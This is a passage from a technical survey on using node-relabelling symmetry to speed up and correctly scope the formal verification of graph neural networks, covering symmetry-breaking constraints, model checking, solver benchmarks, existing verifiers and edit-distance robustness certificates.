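A solver usually adds a *symmetry-breaking constraint* rather than listing one graph per orbit. This condition is meant to remove duplicate numberings while keeping at least one numbering of each graph. Itzhakov and Codish's definition requires every graph that meets the problem's original conditions to have a relabelling that meets both those conditions and the new one. A proof can be worthless if it ignores the original conditions.

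Let S be the set of three-node graphs in which node 1 is isolated and 2-3 is an edge. Suppose someone adds the rule "node 1 has the highest degree", because any graph can be renumbered to satisfy it. In S, node 1 has degree 0 and the other two nodes have degree 1, so the rule removes every graph. The solver has no graphs left to search and finds no counterexample, so the verifier reports that the property holds. It would also report that the toy network's output is at least 1,000, although the output is 5 when all features equal 1.

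The same rule is valid for the set of all three-node graphs with exactly one edge. It deletes the graph with edge 2-3 but keeps its relabellings with edges 1-2 and 1-3, which are also in the set. One repair is therefore to remove the node numbers from S before adding the rule, so that S reads "one node is isolated and the other two share an edge". If the network is invariant and the condition concerns only its output, enlarging S in this way loses no precision, because the new graphs give the same outputs as the old ones. Another is to keep S and use only rules that renumber nodes 2 and 3.

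Asking the solver whether any graph satisfies all the constraints would expose this mistake, but it would not expose a rule that wrongly excludes only some graphs. If S also contained the triangle, the rule would keep it, because its three nodes tie for the highest degree. The solver would then find a graph, but the verifier would still skip the one with a single edge.

Whether a rule is safe can depend on how the nodes happen to be numbered. Itzhakov and Codish keep the numbering whose adjacency matrix comes first in dictionary order, reading the entries above the diagonal row by row. For a single edge on three nodes, the candidates are 100, 010 and 001, and the rule keeps 001, which is edge 2-3. The rule therefore works for S, but it would delete everything if S instead had node 3 isolated and an edge 1-2. They state that their rule works for any graph search problem, but the proof needs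 the allowed set to contain every relabelling of its members, a property they describe only as typical.

Zhang, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing over trained GNNs via symmetry breaking*, add constraints to a mixed-integer program that searches for molecules. They prove that every connected graph has at least one numbering that satisfies them. One constraint requires every node after the first to have a lower-numbered neighbour, which is impossible in a disconnected graph. This is fine for molecules, whose graphs should be connected anyway. But in the earlier robustness example, the same constraint would exclude both edge deletions and leave only the outputs 16 and 21. A verifier would then report that the toy network is robust with a threshold of 15, although the deletions give 13 and 10.

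Two rules that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. "Node 1 has the highest degree" and "node 1 has the smallest feature" each allow at least one numbering of every graph. But on a three-node path with features 1, 2, 4 in that order, the first rule requires node 1 to be the middle node and the second requires it to be an end node, so no numbering satisfies both. Zhang and colleagues rule out this conflict for their constraints by proving that, whichever node comes first, the other nodes can be ordered to satisfy the remaining constraints.

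Such mistakes are common enough that Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables*, call symmetry breaking "notoriously difficult to implement correctly". They have the solver write a proof, which a separate, formally verified program checks. The proof must show, among other things, that the original conditions still hold after the symmetry exchanges the variables. For S, the conditions are e₁₂ = 0, e₁₃ = 0 and e₂₃ = 1. Swapping nodes 1 and 2 exchanges e₁₃ and e₂₃, so the proof would have to derive e₁₃ = 1 from e₁₃ = 0, and the checker would reject it.

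In Anders and colleagues' experiments, writing these proofs added only a constant overhead to the running time of symmetry breaking. Their proof format covers linear inequalities over 0/1 variables. A GNN's mixed-integer program usually also has variables for real-valued features and node values, so the format would need an extension to cover it.

### Properties of single nodes

If a network gives one output per node, a property concerns a graph and a target node, and relabelling must apply to both. If P relabels node v as w, the pair (G, v) becomes (PG, w), and equivariance ensures that the output at w in PG equals the output at v in G. The reduction then applies to pairs as it did to graphs.

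With all features equal to 1, the toy network gives each node 1 plus its number of neighbours. Three-node graphs have 8 × 3 = 24 pairs of a graph and a target, and these fall into six orbits:

- any node of the empty graph;
- the isolated node, or an end of the edge, in a graph with one edge;
- the middle, or an end, of a path;
- any node of the triangle.

Six checks therefore cover all 24 pairs. If the property always concerns node 1, there are only eight pairs, and the verifier may use only renumberings that leave node 1 in place. The only nontrivial one swaps nodes 2 and 3, which reduces the eight pairs to six. In general, fixing one target node lowers the maximum reduction factor from n! to (n−1)!.

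Relabelling the graph but still asking about a node's old number is a mistake. Suppose the graph with the edge 2-3 represents all one-edge graphs. Node 1 is isolated in it and gets the value 1. A verifier would be wrong to conclude that node 1 gets 1 in every one-edge graph, because it gets 2 in the graph with the edge 1-2.

When an output belongs to a pair of nodes, as in predicting whether a drug might treat a disease, the same relabelling must apply to the graph and both nodes. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* states more generally that renumbering the nodes also permutes larger groups of nodes, and that an equivariant network permutes its outputs in the same way.

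### Properties that compare two graphs

The property "adding an edge never lowers the score" involves two graphs, G and G′, where G′ is G plus one edge. Both must be relabelled by the same permutation P, so that PG′ is still PG plus one edge. An invariant network then gives PG the same score as G, and PG′ the same score as G′.

Relabelling the two graphs separately would not change either score, but the second graph might no longer be the first plus an edge. Putting a symmetry-breaking constraint on each graph is therefore unsafe. For example, with four nodes and the possible edges in the order 1-2, 1-3, 1-4, 2-3, 2-4, 3-4, the dictionary-order rule keeps only one graph with a single edge, 000001 (the edge 3-4). For two edges that share no node, it keeps only 001100 (the edges 1-4 and 2-3). Adding an edge to the first graph cannot produce the second, so the verifier never checks the case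 where the added edge shares no node with the existing one.

An invariant network can violate the property at exactly this step. Suppose a GNN counts the nodes that have one neighbour and outputs −1 if there are four of them and 0 otherwise. Among four-node graphs, only those with two separate edges get −1. Adding the second edge lowers the score from 0 to −1, and no other added edge lowers it. A verifier that applies the constraint to both graphs would miss this violation and wrongly conclude that adding an edge never lowers the score.

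Constraining only G is safe if G's allowed set contains every numbering of each graph in it. For any pair (G, G′), some permutation P turns G into its representative, and the verifier still considers PG′. On three nodes, there are 12 pairs consisting of a graph and the same graph with one edge added. Constraining G to one numbering per orbit leaves six: three ways to add an edge to the empty graph, two for the single edge and one for the path. Automorphisms of G make some of these additions equivalent, so only three pairs are distinct up to relabelling both graphs together.

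If the property concerns a single node's score, the same relabelling must be applied to that node and to both graphs. For example, "adding an edge never lowers node v's score" is a property of the triple (G, G′, v).

### The same rule in model checking

Verification researchers worked out these requirements in the 1990s for systems such as several programs running at once. *Model checking* explores the states that such a system can reach and checks whether they satisfy a formula about its behaviour over time. If the programs are identical, exchanging two of them turns each state into an equivalent one. The checker can then explore a *quotient*, a smaller model with one state from each orbit.

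In *Symmetry in Temporal Logic Model Checking*, Miller, Donaldson and Calder illustrate this with two processes that share a resource. Each process is neutral, trying to enter its critical section, or inside it, and a token determines which one may enter. The rules allow 12 reachable states, which form six mirrored pairs, so the quotient has six states. The property "the two processes are never both in the critical section" is unchanged when we exchange the processes, so proving it on the quotient proves it for the full model. The property "process 2 is never in the critical section" changes under the exchange. It holds in their quotient, which represents each mirrored pair by a state in which process 2 is outside its critical section, but it is false in the full model. Relying on the quotient for this property is the same mistake as relabelling a graph without updating the target node's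 label to match.

Methods from the 1990s therefore restrict which symmetries a checker may use. According to *Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking*, Clarke, Filkorn and Jha (*Exploiting symmetry in temporal logic model checking*, 1993) use only symmetries that preserve the basic statements in the formula. Emerson and Sistla (*Symmetry and Model Checking*, 1996) require every permutation to preserve both the system and the formula. If few permutations preserve a complex formula, Emerson and Sistla suggest splitting it into parts and checking each part with its own symmetries.

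Checking a formula on the quotient can give the wrong answer even when the formula as a whole is symmetric. The formula "Process 1 can reach the critical section, and process 2 can reach the critical section" keeps its meaning when we exchange the processes, and it is true in the full model. But in the six-state quotient, process 2 never appears in the critical section, so the second half is false and the checker wrongly rejects the formula. Emerson and Sistla prevent this by requiring the permutations to preserve the relevant parts of the formula too.

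Symmetry reduction can leave far fewer cases for interchangeable processes than for graphs. Emerson and Sistla show that n fully interchangeable processes with l local states each have about l^n joint states, but only about n^l up to exchange when n is much larger than l. With ten processes and three local states, 59,049 joint states reduce to 66, because only the number of processes in each local state matters. A graph also depends on which pairs of nodes have edges, so node features and degrees alone do not usually determine it. Ten nodes still give 12 million graphs when relabellings are counted as the same graph.

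Some tools restrict their language so that users cannot write asymmetric properties. *Exploiting Symmetry*, a tutorial page for the model checker SMV, describes the scalarset, a data type for interchangeable indices. A program may test whether two of these indices are equal but may not mention a particular one, so "process 2" cannot appear in a formula. A property language for GNNs could ban node numbers in the same way and allow phrases such as "every node" or "any two neighbours".

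*Symmetry and Reduced Symmetry In Model Checking* describes a second family of methods, which use all the system's symmetries and annotate the quotient with the information it would otherwise lose. Miller and colleagues explain that each annotation is a permutation recording how the chosen representative differs from the state the system would have reached. The checker can then follow process 2 through the quotient even when its number changes. A GNN verifier can likewise store the permutation that produced each representative and apply its inverse to report a counterexample in the user's own numbering.

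## How much work solvers save

Skipping duplicate numberings saves the most work when the graph is completely unknown, as when a chemist asks whether any molecule with five atoms gets an output above some threshold. It often saves little when the verifier searches only slight changes to one known graph, because most renumberings of that graph give matrices that are not among the allowed inputs.

### Three constraints for an unknown graph

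Zhang and colleagues look for the graph on which a trained GNN has its lowest output. Every edge and every feature is a variable in a mixed-integer program. This is also a verification problem, since the output stays above a threshold on all allowed graphs exactly when its minimum does. They number the N nodes from 0 to N−1 and add three constraints:

- **S1:** every node except node 0 has a neighbour with a lower number.
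- **S2:** no node has a smaller feature code than node 0.
- **S3:** for consecutive nodes v and v+1, starting from v = 1, the neighbour set of v does not come after that of v+1 in dictionary order. The comparison ignores any edge between v and v+1.

S1 comes from a 2022 master's thesis by Tom McDonald, who used it to keep each molecule connected. It also removes some duplicate numberings, but many remain.

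S2 needs a rule that turns a node's features into a single number. In the molecular program, each atom has 16 yes/no features, which record its element, how many neighbours and hydrogen atoms it has, and whether it has a double or triple bond. Zhang and colleagues read these as the digits of a binary number. With the elements in the order carbon, nitrogen, oxygen, sulphur, a carbon atom has 1 as its first digit and therefore a larger code than an atom of any other element. Ethanol has two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom (hydrogen atoms are not nodes), so its oxygen atom has the lowest code and becomes node 0. Any other rule would also be valid, but one that gives many nodes the same lowest code removes few duplicates.

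For S3, each neighbour set becomes a list in increasing order, padded with the number N until it has N−1 entries. In a four-node graph, {0, 3} becomes 0, 3, 4 and {0} becomes 0, 4, 4. The set {0, 3} therefore comes before {0}, and the empty set comes last. To express this order as a linear inequality that a solver can use, Zhang and colleagues give neighbour u the weight 2^(N−u−1). With four nodes the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so {0, 3} has a total of 9 and {0} has a total of 8. An earlier set always has a higher total, so S3 requires node v's total to be at least node v+1's.

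Take the path a-b-c-d and suppose that S2 makes b node 0. The other three nodes can have the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in six ways. S1 requires c to come before d, which leaves three:

- With a = 1, c = 2 and d = 3, node 1 has the set {0}, worth 8, and node 2 has {0, 3}, worth 9. This breaks S3.
- With c = 1, d = 2 and a = 3, node 2 has {1}, worth 4, and node 3 has {0}, worth 8. This also breaks S3.
- With c = 1, a = 2 and d = 3, the totals are 9, 8 and 4, as S3 requires.

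One numbering is left. The exception for the edge between v and v+1 matters in a triangle, where node 1 has the neighbours {0, 2} and node 2 has {0, 1}. Without the exception, node 2's set would come first and break the rule. All six numberings of an unlabelled triangle give the same adjacency matrix, so the rule would then exclude the triangle.

### Why every connected graph keeps a numbering

To prove that S3 loses nothing, Zhang and colleagues give an algorithm that numbers any graph in a way that satisfies it. The algorithm starts with one node numbered 0 and assigns the remaining numbers in order. To choose the node that gets number s, it takes three steps:

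1. For each unnumbered node, list the neighbours that already have numbers.
2. Put the unnumbered nodes in dictionary order of these lists and give them temporary numbers from s upwards. Nodes with equal lists share a number, and a node with r others strictly ahead of it gets s + r.
3. Write out each unnumbered node's full neighbour set using the permanent and temporary numbers. The node whose set comes first gets the permanent number s, and if several tie, any of them will do.

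On the path with b = 0, nodes a and c are neighbours of node 0, so both get the temporary number 1. Node d has no numbered neighbour and gets 3. The full sets are then {0} for a, {0, 3} for c and {1} for d. The set {0, 3} comes first, so c becomes node 1. In the next round a has {0} and d has {1}, so a becomes node 2 and d becomes node 3. This is the numbering that remained after S3. Without temporary numbers, a and c would have tied in the first round, and choosing a would have broken the constraint.

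Suppose, for contradiction, that the algorithm produces a numbering that breaks S3, and let u and w, numbered s and s+1, be the first consecutive pair that breaks it. If we ignore any edge between u and w, their neighbour lists agree up to some position, where w's entry comes before u's.

If u has no neighbour left at that position, w has all of u's neighbours and at least one more. Then w's set would have come first when the algorithm chose u, which is impossible. Otherwise u has a neighbour p at that position and w has a neighbour q with a lower final number than p. When the algorithm chose u over w, p's temporary number was no higher than q's. Giving u its permanent number then gave p one more numbered neighbour but did not give q one, because q is not a neighbour of u. So p moved strictly ahead of q. Zhang and colleagues prove that a node that is strictly ahead at any stage ends up with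 the lower final number. So p's final number is lower than q's, which contradicts the choice of q.

S1 then follows from S3 if the graph is connected. If some node had no lower-numbered neighbour, a later node would have one, and S3 would have required that later node to come first. Every connected graph therefore has at least one numbering that satisfies all three constraints, which the algorithm produces when number 0 goes to a node with the smallest feature code. The program's chemical rules apply to all atoms alike, so a permitted molecule is still permitted after renumbering.

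### How many duplicates disappear

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the constraints with a six-node graph whose nodes all have different features. The node that S2 makes node 0 happens to be a neighbour of all the others. They report 720 numberings without constraints, 636 with S1, 120 with S1 and S2, and 4 with all three.

The figure of 636 appears to be a mistake. The graph has 10 edges, so 5 of its 15 pairs of nodes have no edge. S1 forbids giving such a pair the numbers 0 and 1, which rules out 5 × 2 × 4! = 240 numberings and leaves at most 480. A full count from the neighbour lists in the paper's appendix gives 396. The figures 120 and 4 are correct for the same graph, and the theorem does not depend on the example.

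The four surviving numberings show that S3 does not remove every duplicate. Two of the nodes have the same neighbours apart from each other. S3 does not use features, so it cannot determine which of the two should come first.

To measure the effect on molecules, Zhang and colleagues used the commercial solver Gurobi to list every structure that their chemical rules allow. They took the permitted elements and the limits on bonds and rings from QM7 and QM9, two datasets of small molecules. The table gives the number of solutions, and each count had a 48-hour limit.

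| Atoms | QM7, S1 | QM7, S1 and S2 | QM7, all three | QM9, S1 | QM9, S1 and S2 | QM9, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 112 | 37 | 37 | 175 | 54 | 54 |
| 4 | 3,323 | 726 | 416 | 4,536 | 1,077 | 631 |
| 5 | 67,020 | 11,747 | 3,003 | 117,188 | 21,441 | 5,860 |
| 6 | timed out | 443,757 | 50,951 | timed out | 527,816 | 59,492 |
| 7 | timed out | timed out | 504,952 | timed out | timed out | 776,567 |

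For five atoms, S2 and S3 together remove 96% of the QM7 solutions (a factor of about 22) and 95% of the QM9 solutions (a factor of about 20). The baseline already includes S1, so the reduction from all possible numberings is larger. S3 has no effect on three atoms because it only compares whether nodes 1 and 2 are neighbours of node 0, and S1 already ensures that node 1 is. S3 contributes more as molecules get larger, but the number of different molecules also grows. With eight atoms, even the program with all three constraints did not finish within the time limit.

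### Solving times

A branch-and-bound solver never lists every solution, so the time saved can't be read directly from the drop in the number of solutions. Zhang and colleagues therefore also timed the search for the molecule with the lowest predicted value. For each dataset and molecule size, they ran Gurobi ten times on each of five trained GNNs, giving 50 runs with a limit of ten hours each. The table shows how many runs finished and their average time. All runs use the program that replaces each product of an edge variable and a node value with linear inequalities, and all include S1.

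| Atoms | QM7, S1 only | QM7, all three | QM9, S1 only | QM9, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 runs, 514 s | 50 runs, 114 s | 50 runs, 258 s | 50 runs, 167 s |
| 5 | 50 runs, 6,369 s | 50 runs, 501 s | 50 runs, 3,242 s | 50 runs, 1,127 s |
| 6 | 10 runs, 21,484 s | 47 runs, 4,700 s | 29 runs, 12,625 s | 50 runs, 1,985 s |
| 7 | none | 49 runs, 10,802 s | 1 run, 6,210 s | 49 runs, 6,586 s |
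| 8 | none | 12 runs, 6,606 s | none | 29 runs, 17,864 s |

The rows for four and five atoms are the fairest comparison because every run finished. With five atoms, the extra constraints made the search about 13 times faster on QM7 and 3 times faster on QM9, although they cut the number of solutions by a similar factor on both datasets. For larger molecules, the average times leave out runs that hit the time limit, so they understate the benefit. For seven-atom QM9 molecules, the average is slightly lower without the extra constraints, but only because just one of those runs finished.

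On QM7, most of the time saved comes from the proof stage. With five atoms and S1 alone, Gurobi took 729 seconds on average to find the best molecule and another 5,640 seconds to prove that no better one exists. With all three constraints, the two stages took 205 and 296 seconds. This is promising for verification, because a verifier must complete the proof stage before it can report a property as proven. Duplicate numberings do less harm when it searches for a counterexample, because it needs to find only one numbering of one graph that violates the property.

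### Why a general solver misses the symmetry

Mixed-integer solvers already look for symmetry in the mixed-integer program, though not in the GNN's input graph. They build a graph whose nodes are the program's variables and constraints, and search for automorphisms of that graph. The open-source solver SCIP uses a tool called BLISS for this. If some variables turn out to be interchangeable, the solver can fix variables or prune branches that would repeat earlier work.

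Renumbering the atoms of a molecule is a symmetry of this kind, but a complicated one because it exchanges many variables at once. Swapping atoms 1 and 2 exchanges their feature variables, their edges to every other atom, and their values in every layer of the network. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a program describing four atoms has 616 continuous and 411 binary variables after Gurobi has simplified it. A person who knows that the program describes four atoms has only 4! = 24 renumberings to consider, but the solver has no access to the input graph and must search for symmetries among 1,027 variables.

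S1 makes the solver's job harder still because it removes symmetries from the program. It requires node 2 to have an edge to node 0 or 1, and node 3 to have an edge to node 0, 1 or 2. Swapping nodes 2 and 3 changes these constraints, so the swap is no longer a symmetry of the program, even though the GNN gives the same output before and after it. All the timed programs include S1, so the experiments do not show how much Gurobi could save by itself on a program that treats all nodes alike.

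Zhang and colleagues compare their problem with assigning jobs to identical machines. If each job goes to exactly one machine, the assignments form a table with a row for each job and a column for each machine, and putting the columns in dictionary order handles the symmetry well. Graph symmetry is harder to handle because renumbering the nodes permutes the rows and columns of the adjacency matrix together. S3 extends the column rule to this case. It works for any function of a graph that doesn't depend on the numbering, not just GNNs, and can be used with solvers other than mixed-integer programming solvers.

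### Later work on unknown graphs

*Beyond Adjacency* (Zhang and Misener, 2025) extends the method to searches that require more information about a graph than its edges. The program has a variable for each possible edge, plus variables for whether node u can reach node v, the shortest distance between them, and whether a third node w lies on a shortest path from u to v. On the path 1-2-3, for example, the distance from 1 to 3 is 2, and node 2 lies on the shortest path. A ten-node graph needs 1,300 variables, and 1,000 of them describe which nodes lie on shortest paths.

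Extra variables can also create duplicate solutions. If the constraints allowed two values for the distance between two nodes, the solver would treat one graph as two solutions. Zhang and Misener prove that each labelled graph corresponds to exactly one assignment of the variables. If every node can reach every other, they can reduce the number of variables and constraints from the order of n³ to n², but the smaller program no longer tracks the shortest path between every pair of nodes.

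They also improve the symmetry-breaking constraints. The 2023 theorem assumes that some node already has the number 0, and S2 uses the features to choose it. The new version does not need this node to be chosen in advance, which helps when the nodes have no features to distinguish them. Zhang and Misener add stronger constraints for directed graphs without cycles, which can describe the layers of a neural network, and report that the constraints remove most duplicates. Their main aim is to find the best graph for some purpose, such as a molecule or a network design, but a verifier that searches all graphs of a given size could use the same program.

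### Small changes to one known graph

S1 to S3 are no longer safe when a robustness question starts from one known graph G, because they may exclude the only numbering in which an allowed graph appears, as the three-node path example showed for S1.

A verification problem may retain some symmetry. This *residual symmetry* consists of the relabellings P that leave both the input graph G and the property unchanged. Each P must be an automorphism of G and preserve everything specified in the property: the target node, the node pairs whose edges may change, the limits on changes at each node, and the permitted range of each feature. If G′ is an allowed change of G, then so is PG′, and by the reduction described earlier, the verifier needs to check only one of the two.

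In one example, a hub has six leaves with the same features, and an attacker may delete up to two edges. This allows 22 graphs, one with no deletions, six with one and 15 with two. Any permutation of the leaves is a residual symmetry, so only the number of deletions matters and three cases remain. If every node has the feature 1, the toy network outputs 7 plus twice the number of edges, which gives 19, 17 and 15 for zero, one and two deletions. Running the network on these three cases proves that the output never falls below 15.

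The saving shrinks as the leaves become less alike:

| Hub with six leaves, up to two deletions | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| All leaves identical, output for the hub or the whole graph | 3 |
| All leaves identical, output for one particular leaf | 5 |
| Three leaves of one kind and three of another | 6 |
| All leaves different | 22 |

When the property concerns one leaf, the verifier must separate the deletions that involve that leaf from those that do not. There is one case with no deletions, two cases with one deletion and two with two deletions, for a total of five. If all six leaves have different features, the only automorphism is the trivial one, and the verifier must check all 22 graphs. The same is true if the leaves start with equal features but the attacker may change each leaf's features by a different amount.

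Differences in the written budgets do not always reduce symmetry. If the attacker may delete up to one edge at some leaves and up to two at others, both budgets allow the same deletions, because each leaf has only one edge. The set of allowed graphs is therefore as symmetric as it would be with equal budgets. A program that compared only the written budgets would treat the leaves as different and miss the saving.

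A few linear constraints let a solver use the symmetry of the identical leaves. Let dᵢ be 1 if the attacker deletes the edge to leaf i and 0 otherwise. Requiring d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ d₆ allows only three choices: no deletion, the edge to leaf 1, or the edges to leaves 1 and 2. With 20 identical leaves and up to five deletions, similar constraints would reduce the number of graphs to check from 21,700 to six.

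Residual symmetry does not identify every duplicate. For example, if all nodes in the path 1-2-3-4 have equal features, deleting edge 1-2 and adding edge 1-4 gives the path 2-3-4-1, a relabelling of the original. The only nontrivial automorphism of the original path reverses it, and reversal does not turn one of these graphs into the other. An invariant network gives both graphs the same output, so a verifier could skip one of them, but it would have to compare the allowed graphs to detect the match. Residual symmetry is easier to use because the verifier can find it from G and the property before the search begins.

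The amount of residual symmetry in real inputs depends heavily on their features. In Cora each paper has 1,433 features, so two papers with the same features and neighbours are probably rare. MUTAG, a set of 188 nitro compounds, is more promising because its seven node features record only the element. A nitro group has two oxygen atoms attached to a nitrogen atom, and swapping the oxygen atoms leaves the graph unchanged if the GNN doesn't use bond types. A single swap like this reduces the number of cases by at most a factor of 2.

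### What current verifiers do

Existing exact verifiers specify the allowed changes by node number. SCIP-MPNN, the verifier by Hojny and colleagues, has a binary variable for each possible edge and limits the number of changes both in total and at each node. It takes its GNN encoding from the 2023 work on molecules, and Shiqiang Zhang, Juan Campos and Ruth Misener co-wrote both papers. But the verifier does not use S2 or S3, which makes sense for a search around a fixed graph.

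Hojny and colleagues' graph classification experiments would allow residual symmetry. Each node's limit depends only on its degree and the highest degree in the graph, so an automorphism, which preserves degrees, also preserves the limits. The attacker may change any edge, and there is no target node, so every automorphism of the input graph and its features is a residual symmetry.

Their method saves work by using the attacker's budget to tighten the bounds on each node's value. A simple bound on a sum over neighbours allows for the worst possible set of neighbours. The tighter bound starts from the node's actual neighbours and allows only as many changes as the budget permits. On ENZYMES, a dataset of 600 protein graphs, this raised the number of solved problems from 5,579 to 5,831 out of 5,915 in the main setting, and the average time fell from 606 to 231 seconds. The gain comes from the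 requirement that the changed graph resemble the original, not from symmetry between nodes.

Liu and colleagues' verifier, GNNev, gives each changeable edge its own yes/no variable, which records whether the attacker changes it. For a target node, it includes only the nodes close enough to affect the output. It adds the network's layers to the program one at a time, starting from the last, and stops early if the partial program rules out an attack.

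The full program has at most 5N²D real variables, N² yes/no variables and 8ND + 2 constraints, where N is the number of relevant nodes, counting identical nodes separately, and D is the sum of the sizes of the node vectors across the layers. For the hub with six leaves and the one-layer toy network, N is 7 and D is 2, so the limits are 490 real variables, 49 yes/no variables and 114 constraints. The ordering d₁ ≥ d₂ ≥ … ≥ d₆ would add five constraints to this program, so any saving would come from a shorter search.

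*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) presents RobLight, a tool that avoids general solvers. RobLight first treats every changeable edge as unknown. It runs the GNN on the completed graph closest to the original to check whether that graph is an attack, and calculates bounds on the output over all possible completions. If neither test settles whether an attack exists, the tool picks an unknown edge and considers separately the cases where it is present and absent.

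In the worst case, the work in this search doubles with each unknown edge. Lu and colleagues state that the robustness problem is NP-complete even for one fixed GNN and very simple changes, so no known method avoids exponential time on all inputs. Using residual symmetry doesn't avoid this in general, because a graph whose nodes all have different features has no such symmetry.

RobLight is nevertheless fast on most of the tested inputs. With four-layer GNNs that sum over neighbours, it solved 10,826 of 10,832 problems on Cora within the limit of 300 seconds, and took 0.22 seconds on average. GNNev solved 8,122, with an average of 23 seconds for those. RobLight reuses calculations for nodes that a change does not affect, and gives priority to deciding edges close to the target node. Lu and colleagues attribute its advantage to using the structure of the GNN, which a solver such as Gurobi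 cannot recover from a list of constraints. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about node numberings.

NNV3, the tool by Tumlin and colleagues, keeps the graph fixed and varies only the features, so it has no edge variables and no choices of edges for symmetry to reduce. It represents a set of feature values as a central point plus weighted combinations of other vectors, with linear limits on the weights, and stores the graph's adjacency alongside. Symmetry could still avoid repeated calculation. If identical leaves have the same feature ranges, an equivariant network gives each of them the same range of possible values, so a tool could calculate that range for one leaf and copy it to the others.

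The methods these four groups describe do not use node symmetry. SCIP-MPNN and GNNev may still benefit from it indirectly, because they use SCIP or Gurobi, which look for symmetry automatically. Their encodings do not impose S1, so a symmetry between identical leaves could remain in the program for the solver to find. Neither group measures whether this happens. RobLight uses its own search, so it gets no such help.

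Adding residual symmetry to these tools looks practical. A program such as BLISS could search for it in the input graph, using different colours for nodes with different features or limits and a separate colour for the target. MUTAG graphs have 18 nodes on average, far fewer than the variables in a verification program. An edge-by-edge search like RobLight's could use the result directly. Suppose the search has shown that no attack on the hub deletes the edge to leaf 1. By symmetry, no attack deletes the edge to any other leaf, so the search can mark all the remaining edges as present. Applying the same rule within the branch where the edge to leaf 1 is absent leaves at most three complete graphs to check instead of 22.

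## What a robustness guarantee covers when node order does not matter

Robustness properties for graphs usually limit how many edges an attacker may add or delete, but this count depends on how the nodes are numbered. The paths 1-2-3-4 and 3-1-4-2 share no edge, so turning the first into the second takes three deletions and three insertions. But if all nodes have the same features, the two paths are the same graph with different node numbers. Deleting edge 2-3 from the first path counts as only one change, although it splits the path in two.

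Researchers call a proof of robustness at a given input a *certificate*. A certificate for up to five edge changes to the path 1-2-3-4 seems to leave out the path 3-1-4-2, which is six changes away. Raising the limit to six would include it, but four nodes have only six pairs, so the certificate would then cover every graph on those nodes, and the network would have to give the same answer for all 64.

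### Distance after the best relabelling

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, renumber the second graph to match the first as closely as possible before they count the differences. If d(G, G′) is the original distance, the new one is

d\*(G, G′) = the minimum of d(G, PG′) over all permutations P.

They derive this formula from three requirements:

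- Every relabelling of G′ must be at the same distance from G.
- The new distance must never exceed the original one, so that graphs that were close stay close.
- The new distance must be the largest function that meets the first two requirements. Otherwise, a function that is always 0 would qualify.

The minimum of d(G, PG′) over all P is the only function that meets all three requirements. By the first requirement, d\*(G, G′) equals d\*(G, PG′), and by the second, that is at most d(G, PG′). This holds for every P, so d\*(G, G′) can't exceed the minimum. The minimum itself meets the first two requirements, so it is the largest function that does.

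When d counts changed edges, d\* is the *graph edit distance*, the fewest edge insertions and deletions that turn one graph into a relabelling of the other. The two four-node paths are at distance 0. Schuchardt and colleagues present their contribution as the argument for using this existing distance to define robustness. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) uses the same idea to study how much a GNN's output can vary, measuring the change to a graph under the permutation that minimizes it.

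Relabelling a graph moves each node's features with the node, so features can increase the distance between two graphs. Suppose node 1 has a different feature from the other three and the attacker may change only edges. Node 1 is an end of the path 1-2-3-4 but a middle node of 3-1-4-2, so the two paths are no longer relabellings of each other. Their edit distance is 2, because deleting edge 2-3 and adding edge 1-3 turns the first path into 2-1-3-4, which has node 1 as a middle node and is therefore a relabelling of the second.

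### Comparing the outputs of single nodes

If a network gives one output per node, renumbering the nodes can make a correct answer look like an error. For example, a classifier might label each node of a path as "end" or "middle". On the path 1-2-3-4, the outputs for nodes 1 to 4 are end, middle, middle, end. If the path is renumbered as 3-1-4-2, they are middle, end, end, middle. Both sets of outputs are correct, even though all four outputs have changed.

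The comparison must therefore undo the relabelling first. Let D measure the difference between two sets of outputs, for example as the number of nodes whose label differs. Schuchardt and colleagues call the prediction f(G) robust if

D(f(G), P^T f(PG′)) ≤ δ

for every graph G′ with d(G, G′) ≤ r and every permutation P. Here r limits the change to the input and δ the change to the output, and P^T reverses the renumbering. An output for the whole graph has nothing to reverse, so the P^T drops out.

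The definition compares outputs after reversing the particular renumbering that produced the input. Choosing whichever rearrangement gives the best match, regardless of that renumbering, would be too lenient. A faulty classifier could answer end, middle, middle, end for nodes 1 to 4 under every numbering. On the path 3-1-4-2 it would be wrong about all four nodes, but its outputs would still match the original ones if they could be rearranged freely.

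### Why an ordinary certificate is enough

Checking every permutation as well as every edge change looks like far more work than ordinary robustness, which uses only the numbering given. Schuchardt and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that an equivariant network needs no extra work, because it is robust in the new sense exactly when it is robust in the ordinary sense. The proof takes one line. Equivariance means that f(PG′) = P f(G′), so

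P^T f(PG′) = P^T P f(G′) = f(G′).

The quantity that the definition limits is therefore D(f(G), f(G′)) for every P, which is what ordinary robustness limits.

If a network is equivariant or invariant, a certificate for r edge changes covers every graph within edit distance r. For any graph G′ within edit distance r of G, some relabelling PG′ differs from G in at most r edges, so the certificate covers PG′ and, by the network's symmetry, G′ as well. The reduction theorem enlarges the covered set in the same way for whole-graph outputs. By Proposition 2, this larger set is the right one to consider when the node numbering is arbitrary.

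For the path 1-2-3-4 with equal features and at most one edge change, a verifier checks seven graphs: the path itself and one for each pair of nodes. They belong to five orbits, or sets of graphs that differ only in node numbering, which have 12, 12, 12, 3 and 3 members. A proof for the seven therefore covers 42 of the 64 graphs on four numbered nodes. This wider coverage does not make the network harder to fool, because the other 35 graphs are renumbered copies of the seven.

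The verifier never has to compute an edit distance, which helps because deciding whether two graphs are within a given edit distance is NP-hard. That problem arises only when someone wants to know whether the guarantee covers a particular graph. One renumbering of its nodes that leaves at most r differences from the original graph is enough to show that it does, but such a renumbering may be hard to find.

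Proposition 2 does not imply that symmetric networks resist attacks better than others. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) does report that image classifiers designed around rotation and scaling withstood attacks better, even without training on attacked images. Schuchardt and colleagues attacked a GNN and a permutation-invariant classifier of 3D shapes and concluded that equivariant models still need to become more robust.

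### Certificates that depend on node numbers

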